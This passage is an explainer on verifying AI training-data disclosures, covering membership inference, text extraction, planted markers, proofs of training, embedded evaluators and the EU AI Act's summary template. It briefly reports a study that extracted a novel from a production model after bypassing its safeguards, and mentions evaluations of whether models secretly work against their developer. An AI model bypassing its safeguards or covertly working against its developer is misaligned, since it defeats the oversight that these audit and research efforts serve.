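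A random sample of conversations can show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a reproduced article, a sample of 20 million would include about 200 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14% either way. A sample is unlikely to help somebody who needs to know what ChatGPT told her on a particular day. Even with names removed, a person who describes her job, town and illness may be identifiable.

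Privacy law did not strictly prevent any of this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* notes that even the EU's data protection regulation has exceptions for legal demands. The users had a more practical complaint, which was that text they had deleted was still stored.

Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of a log for different periods. The time, model version and settings contain little personal information, so a company could keep them for years and delete the conversation much sooner. Deleting the text does not break the hash chain if the chain contains only a fingerprint of each conversation. If the fingerprint is made with a random string that the user also receives, a user who saved her own copy could still prove that it matched the company's record. This approach would have done little for the news organisations,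 which needed to read other people's conversations.

### Cost, and reasons to write less down

Text is cheap to store. The 15 trillion tokens that trained Apertus would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which would cost $1,200 a month to keep at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte. A million conversations a day at ten kilobytes each would add ten gigabytes daily. Video takes more space, since one camera recording at two megabits per second produces about 22 gigabytes a day. Most of the expense probably comes from protecting, indexing and searching the records, as Meta's difficulty in finding one publisher's works suggests. IAPP reports that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

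A more serious obstacle is that a company's records can be used against it in court. Judge Alsup could quote Anthropic's chief executive on avoiding a "slog" because somebody had written it down. A lawyer who reads that ruling may well advise other companies to discuss such things by phone. American courts require a party to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, but before then a company with no specific recordkeeping duty can usually delete its messages on a schedule. Even after that point, some companies are careless. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had left employees to decide which internal chats to keep during antitrust litigation over its app store. He later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

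That kind of inference penalizes companies for missing records, but only if they end up in court. A rule like the SEC's works earlier, because it requires the firm to make the record. Lawmakers can also limit how others use a record, so that people are less afraid to create it. American law, for instance, bars the National Transportation Safety Board from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings, though the agency can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. Similar protection might encourage engineers to write frank accounts of AI incidents. It would be much harder to justify for download logs and test results, because creating them requires no candour and an injured person may need them to prove her case.

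## How a disclosure can be checked

A developer that has kept every download log and test result can still publish a summary that doesn't match them. American food labels have had a similar problem. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both stopped checking labels this way. Training data summaries are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can test the food itself but a finished model doesn't contain the data its developer describes.

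### Two kinds of error

A list of training data can include material the developer never used, or leave out material it did use. Shen and colleagues discuss the first error in terms of precision, the share of the listed data that the developer used, and the second in terms of recall, the share of the used data that it listed. If a developer trained on 100 sources and listed 90, of which it had used 85, the list has a precision of 94% and a recall of 85%.

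An auditor can check precision by testing, for each listed source, whether the model assigns higher probabilities to passages from it than to similar passages that could not have been in its training data. To check recall, she would have to guess which sources are missing, and those could be almost any written work. Developers also have more incentive to omit sources than to add false ones. A developer might list licensed books it didn't use to look respectable, but leaving out a pirated library could save it from a lawsuit.

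### Tests on the model

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a language model's training data. It relies on training raising the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts it was trained on. The tester computes the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that came next, and flags the text as training data if the loss falls below a cut-off. Clichés and legal formulas have a low loss even in documents the model never saw, so better tests correct for how predictable a text is. One such test compares the loss with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

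Even the corrected tests are weak. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.58 or 0.59 for most of the existing tests it compared. When set to wrongly flag 10% of texts from outside the training data, those tests caught only 15% to 18% of the training texts. A word-counting method that doesn't use the model scored 0.49, so the other tests were probably detecting a real but faint trace of training.

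Those models had been fine-tuned, which usually involves far less data than pre-training, where a text may appear once among trillions of tokens. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters, along with comparison models that showed how the loss on a text changes when the training data includes it. The attacks' AUC still stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. An outsider cannot build such comparison models for ChatGPT without many chips and something close to its training data.

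Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, 100 of which a developer used. The test catches 20% of the used works and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These assumed rates are much better than the results on fine-tuned models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not used | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Although the false alarm rate is only 1%, 9 of the 29 accusations, or 31%, are wrong. In general, if the developer used a proportion *π* of the works, and the test flags a proportion *t* of those and a proportion *f* of the others, the share of correct accusations is *πt*/(*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*). If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000 works, the test would flag about two used works and ten unused ones. If the developer had used 100 works, but the false alarm rate were 10% and the catch rate 17.5%, as in the better results on fine-tuned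 models, about 84% of the accusations would be wrong.

The publisher learns very little from a negative result. Before the test, each work had a 10% chance of being in the training data, and a work that the test doesn't flag still has a chance of about 8%. The test also missed 80 of the 100 works in the training data, so it is a poor way to show that a developer's list is complete.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers for relying on average error rates, which give no guarantee for any individual accusation. It proposes controlling the "false identification rate", modelled on a standard method for limiting false discoveries in science. This suits the publisher better because it concerns how many of the 29 flagged works were flagged by mistake. But it helps only if she can measure the test's false alarms correctly, and whether she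 can is disputed.

In *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (2024), Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues argue that a writer usually can't prove a model was trained on her articles by testing the model. She would need texts just like hers that the model certainly never saw. Articles published after the model's release qualify as unseen, but they mention new names and events, so a test that separates them from older articles may only be detecting their age. A defendant could reasonably object that nobody knows how often the test wrongly indicates that a text was used in training.

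### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single works can add up to good evidence about a collection. If the publisher somehow knows the test's error rates, she can estimate how many of her 1,000 works the developer used. She would expect ten flags if the developer had used none, and each used work adds 0.19 flags on average, so 29 flags suggest (29 − 10)/0.19 = 100 used works. The standard error of this estimate is about 26 works. She can therefore be fairly confident that the developer used dozens of her works, but she cannot prove which ones.

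*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, describes a way to test whether a model was trained on an author's work. The author supplies published texts that she suspects were used and comparable texts that she never published, such as drafts. Software combines many weak signs that a text was in the training data and tests whether they are stronger for the published group. On parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, the method distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. That threshold is lenient for a court, since a sound test at that level can give a false alarm in up to one in ten cases where the texts were not used.

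Larger samples make a small difference between two groups of texts much easier to detect. An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations between the groups' scores, if the scores follow bell curves. With 500 texts in each group, that gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. But if the developer used only a tenth of the published texts, the average gap shrinks to about 0.45 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

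Few authors have 500 unpublished texts that match their published ones and can be used for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the comparison texts, then corrects for the differences between human and machine writing. The paper reports high confidence and few false positives, but the result depends on that correction, which a defendant can dispute.

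### Extracting text, and what a match proves

A more persuasive test is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues extracted 95.8% of the same novel nearly verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

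Long matches are very unlikely to be luck. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token of an unfamiliar passage, it would get 50 in a row right only about once in 10^15 attempts. Extraction's main weakness is that it misses much of the text a model was trained on. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books they tested, although the books came from a collection that developers had widely used. Similarly, the 4% for GPT-4.1 is not evidence that OpenAI used less of the novel than Anthropic did.

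Verbatim output also doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu and colleagues found passages that a model completed word for word, removed them from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. Even when they repeated this with stricter filters that removed overlaps as short as five tokens, the new model could still complete some of the missing passages. These included a run of December dates with their weekdays and a list of American presidents with their terms of office.

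These examples are fairly harmless because a model can complete a calendar by learning how calendars work. But the researchers also trained a model to produce a chosen passage using data they designed not to contain it under any reasonable overlap rule. A developer could deliberately do the same with a book, for example by cutting the text into short overlapping fragments.

Choosing a match length is a serious problem for laws or contracts that define membership in a dataset by word overlap. If a work counts as training data when any 50 consecutive words match, a developer could change every fiftieth word of a novel and deny using it. If only five consecutive words must match, nearly every novel will count as part of nearly every dataset because they share ordinary phrases. Liu and colleagues found no single length that works, so a developer who answers whether a particular work was used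 should state the matching rule, and preferably give results for several rules.

Extraction is still useful evidence. A model that recites chapters of a novel must have learned the wording somewhere, but the source could be a pirated copy, a licensed copy or quotations on fan sites. Short or formulaic matches show much less. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated one of Liu and colleagues' experiments with the open model OLMo-2-1B, many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. Thousands of documents contain the same licence, so reciting it doesn't show which of them the model was trained on.

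### Planting a marker

Authors can know how often a test would give a false alarm if they prepare their evidence in advance. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one by lottery, and hides it on her website. After a developer releases a model, she measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model was not trained on her site, the published sentence has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, because she picked it at random. Jie Zhang and colleagues accept random markers of this kind as sound evidence.

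But models often fail to learn a marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times left no detectable trace. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. However, developers routinely remove repeated text, which would delete many of the copies.

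*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a subtler marker. An author makes several paraphrases of each document with a hidden statistical pattern, publishes one version and keeps the others private. A test then compares the model's loss on the public and private versions across the whole collection. In experiments with a model of about a billion parameters, the test detected benchmarks that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. This is a much better result than earlier markers achieved, but the largest models may behave differently.

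Shen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could mark their models' outputs to find out whether a competitor had trained on them. This would help with synthetic data. None of these methods can help an author whose unmarked work a crawler copied in 2021. They also detect only marked work, so an auditor who finds no markers still cannot say the developer's list is complete.

### Proofs of the training run

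Cryptographers have tried to detect omissions by checking the whole training run. If the listed data and code produced the model, an auditor who repeats the run should get the same parameters. Any undisclosed data would have changed the parameters, so the auditor could detect the omission without guessing what was missing.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the order in which it used the data and its other training settings. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next few steps, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. She needs to repeat only some of the run. If a developer cheated in 50 of the 1,000 stretches between saved copies, checking 50 at random would catch it about 93% of the time and take 5% of the computation used in training. If it cheated in only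 one stretch, the same check would miss it 95% of the time.

Storing the evidence is affordable. A thousand copies of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would fill 140 terabytes and cost about $2,800 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Repeating the training steps exactly also requires saving the training software's intermediate values, which take several times more space.

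The weakness of this check is that it requires only a close match. Large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer can hide cheating within them. Jia and colleagues tested their scheme on small image classifiers. Other researchers soon produced fake proofs for such models with less computation than honest training requires, and Fang and colleagues found further attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). Thudi and colleagues (2022) also showed that training on different examples can produce almost the same parameters, so a developer could write a false history that leaves out an embarrassing item.

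*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, adds a check based on memorization. A model briefly does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, so its loss on each batch should be lower in the copy saved after that batch than in the copy saved before. If a developer reported acceptable data in place of the data it actually used, that drop would be missing. In experiments on language models such as GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, the paper's checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. A small undisclosed addition to the training data could still escape detection, because its effect may be smaller than the differences the verifier tolerates. The verifier also needs access to the data and the parameters, which developers would give only to a very trusted party.

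A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing either. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, then proves that training on that dataset produced the model. If the proof covers the run from its random starting point, no other data can have been used. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) demonstrates this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that rate, the proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the larger Apertus model has about 7,000 times as many parameters as that classifier.

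Other systems are much faster. zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, proves a training step in under a second for a simple network with 10 million parameters, but leading language models are far larger. No attack comparable to those on proof-of-learning has broken the mathematics behind these proofs, although software errors could make an implementation insecure.

A proof of training does not show how the developer got the data. Anthropic could in principle have proved that it trained a model on a particular set of files without revealing that it had downloaded them from LibGen. A proof also would not cover the material used to produce any synthetic data.

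A commitment to the dataset is useful even without a proof of training. The developer can arrange the hashes of all its files in a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it, and publish only the top one. It can then prove to an illustrator that her picture is in a set of a billion files by showing her about 30 hashes. If it sorts the files by hash, it can also prove that her picture is absent by showing two adjacent hashes, one lower and one higher than her picture's. These proofs take little computation, but they detect only identical files. They also can't show whether the developer trained on anything outside the committed set.

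Special hardware offers a quicker way to connect a dataset to a model. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that gives the hashes of the program, its inputs and its output. Nvidia added such protection to its AI chips with the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries to language models, though training across thousands of chips is harder. This approach could plausibly work for large models, which are still beyond the reach of zero-knowledge proofs.

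Hardware attestation requires trust in the chips. TEE.fail, an attack announced in October 2025, uses a device built for under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations, including ones that Nvidia's protection relies on. It requires physical access to the machine. A guarded data centre therefore offers some protection to a customer who rents a server there, but a developer that wants to deceive an auditor may own the data centre and so have that access.

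### People inside the company

Inspectors can read download logs and question staff without this mathematics. In 2026 the largest developers began letting outside researchers work in their offices as "embedded" evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the causes of the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does such work itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

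Anthropic made the broadest offer, announcing in October that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides which information falls into them.

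In November OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other assessors' terms at length.

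| Evaluator | Subject | Access to training material | Special limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data, including figures on training computation | Redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Relevant training data and partly trained models | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
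| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of what the model did during that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Transcripts from earlier training and tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally, and problems during training | Models' internal values | OpenAI's general terms; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

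Apollo comes closest to inspecting training data, but it aims to find out whether the training rewarded models for subverting human control, not whether a public description of the data is complete. None of the five projects is meant to check where the data came from or whether rights holders agreed to its use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents evaluators as a way for outsiders to see such material.

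An embedded evaluator could check for omissions much more easily than an outsider. She could draw documents at random from the files used in training and look up each one's source in the published list. If an undisclosed source supplied 1% of the documents, a sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. If it supplied one document in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 5%, so she would also want to search payments, download logs and the crawler's instructions for smaller sources. The company must let her draw the sample herself, because it could easily prepare a copy without the undisclosed sources.

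### The auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalties for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for minimum control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

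The Accord would extend outside scrutiny to companies such as Nvidia and SpaceX, which aren't part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. But accounts of the deadlines say the auditors would examine model safety. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that a technical roadmap due by the end of the year will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The article doesn't mention training data, and an auditor could fully comply with such a brief without examining any.

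The word "auditor" may also overstate the role. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company didn't write. The Accord's minimum control standards are due a month after the auditors, so the first auditors hired may not know what standards to apply.

### Access and independence

METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how inside access can help check a disclosure. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more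 informative. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic openly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

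The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from noted exceptions, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions.

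After the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report, saying the information could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee can question and judge, as one of Bovens's forums should, but it doesn't have the evidence that METR holds.

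Readers who cannot see the evidence need reasons to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they have too few reasons to trust METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end its access at will. The project was small, with METR's staff time at Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

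Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. Publishing that disagreement is some evidence that METR is independent in practice. METR also took no payment from the company beyond free use of its models. But Anthropic's power to end the arrangement matters even if it never uses it, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be selective about which disagreements it raises.

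OpenAI kept more control. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the unredacted report. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. An inspector checking training data would also want to read such messages, to learn why the developer made its choices.

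Outsiders can run membership tests without a developer's permission, so they can be fully independent, but they miss most of the data the developer used. Embedded evaluators could find nearly everything, but so far they have worked only on subjects and terms the developer accepted. A law can grant access without relying on the developer's goodwill, as with the inspection powers of the European Union's AI Office. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a public body paid the evaluators and the law guaranteed them entry, a developer could no longer end an inspection because it disliked the findings.

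## What European Union law requires and how developers have responded

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers that embedded evaluators lack. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task. Article 53 also requires developers to write the documents and publish one of them.

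### Article 53 and the Code of Practice

| Reader | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation: the model's design and size, how the developer trained and tested it, where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and the computing power and energy used |
| Companies building products on the model | What the model can and cannot do, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data |
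| The public | A summary of the training content |

Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so the technical documentation can cover matters a company would not publish. Article 53 also requires a copyright policy. For text and data mining (automated analysis), EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. The policy must explain how the developer finds and respects those opt-outs. Developers of free and open-source models can skip the first two documents unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

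The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to meet most of these duties. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that combines the two private documents and marks who may see each item. Developers use the form to describe how they obtained and selected their data, how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases, and how and why they made their main design choices. The explanation of design choices comes close to the record of reasons that Orr wants, though the public does not see it. Companies that sign the chapter promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release and to protect them from unintended alteration.

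The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Code calls for them to write a safety framework, and its eighth commitment covers responsibility for managing risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must assign four responsibilities inside the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, because a regulator investigating an incident would have someone to question.

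Developers can choose which chapters of the Code to sign, if any. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has set out how its practices align with the Code. A developer that signs nothing has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

### The public summary, field by field

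Developers must write the public summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, from the first large corpus to fine-tuning.

| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Developer and model | Contact details, the versions covered, the EU release date, and any existing model it modified |
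| 1.3 Overall data | A size range and the types of content for text, images, audio and video; the languages; the latest collection date |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rights holders, only that licences exist and which media they cover; for other private data, names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
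| 2.3 Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website, and a list of the main domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its AI or data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about any others |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of, for example, books the developer scanned or examples it paid people to write |
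| 3 Processing | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, a developer ticks one of three: less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls in the same range as a model trained on ten times as many.

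A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. At 100,000 tokens a book, the pirated Books3 collection would contain roughly 20 billion tokens. A developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets above 450 billion tokens, so it could describe a collection the size of Books3 in general terms.

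The template's most specific rule covers scraped websites. A developer must rank the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each and list the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each scraped two million domains, a large company would have to name 200,000 of them and a small company 1,000. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the rule's scope.

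An illustrator who posts her pictures on her own small website would probably not find it on either list, because sites with a lot of content rank higher. If she posts on a large platform, she might find the platform listed, but she would not learn whether the developer took her pictures. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on a domain missing from the list.

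The domain list also covers only websites that the developer scraped or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web pages from Common Crawl could name the archive and list no websites.

The template does not require developers to list individual works, give the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or name the companies that licensed content to them. Developers also do not have to disclose what material a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model learns from it. The Commission reasons that the Act asks for a "summary", which a recital says should be comprehensive without being technically detailed. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the European think tank Open Future describes working with the Mozilla Foundation on a more demanding version. Open Future objects that the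 official template accepts rough ranges instead of precise figures on size, composition and provenance.

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps in the summaries for these models if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap. Even so, a developer that kept poor records of an old model can lawfully publish less about it than one that kept good records. A developer that continues training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

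### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the required public summaries of training content in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they report finding none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that the company did not present as the required summary.

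They graded these five with 242 questions, each about one piece of information. An answer earned full, half or no credit, weighted by importance. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade reflects how easily people can obtain and understand the document.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
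| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

SpeakLeash, a Polish project, lost marks for referring readers to other papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. It answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

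A developer can earn a high grade by filling in the template well without revealing much. The template requires very little information about licensed data, so Bria, which says it trained only on such data, could earn an A for usefulness without naming any licensors. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so a false summary could have scored well if it was clear and complete. One person scored the summaries and another checked the scores, and they did not ask artists or publishers whether the summaries helped them. Mozilla, which had campaigned for a stricter template, funded the study and employs one of its authors.

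The finding that the biggest developers had published nothing still holds. In March the researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that summaries from OpenAI, Google and xAI were still missing. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year between the start of the duty to publish and the start of enforcement. The four small developers had shown that the form was manageable, so difficulty is a weak excuse for the large ones. However, a company with thousands of data sources and many pending lawsuits has more to check.

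### What the large developers have published since

Most large developers have now published some form of training data summary. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which included 80 summaries by early December 2026. The lab had graded 64 of them.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
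| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Only 15 of the 64 earned a B or better for transparency. Of those 15, only Nvidia's came from one of the largest technology companies, and the rest came from smaller developers such as France's Pleias and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

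AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explained these low grades in August, when the lab had found 39 summaries. No developer had said which websites it crawled, although the template calls for this information. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which edition, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which website owners need to know to block it.

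Some of the wording is too vague to hold developers to. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it filtered the data for a particular model. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, which researchers had found in LAION-5B. Google covered a whole family of models in one document, whereas Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate documents that often showed real differences between related models.

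The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the models' other documents. The lab's researchers came across some of the others almost by accident, so a photographer who has never heard of Article 53 would probably struggle to find them.

In December the lab listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. OpenAI's four included GPT-5.6 Sol, although the related GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary. The lab calls the list preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models if their separate summaries would be identical. Outsiders cannot check whether they would be identical without knowing what data each model was trained on.

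### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The main ones, described in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), let the Office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Fines run up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer is itself punishable.

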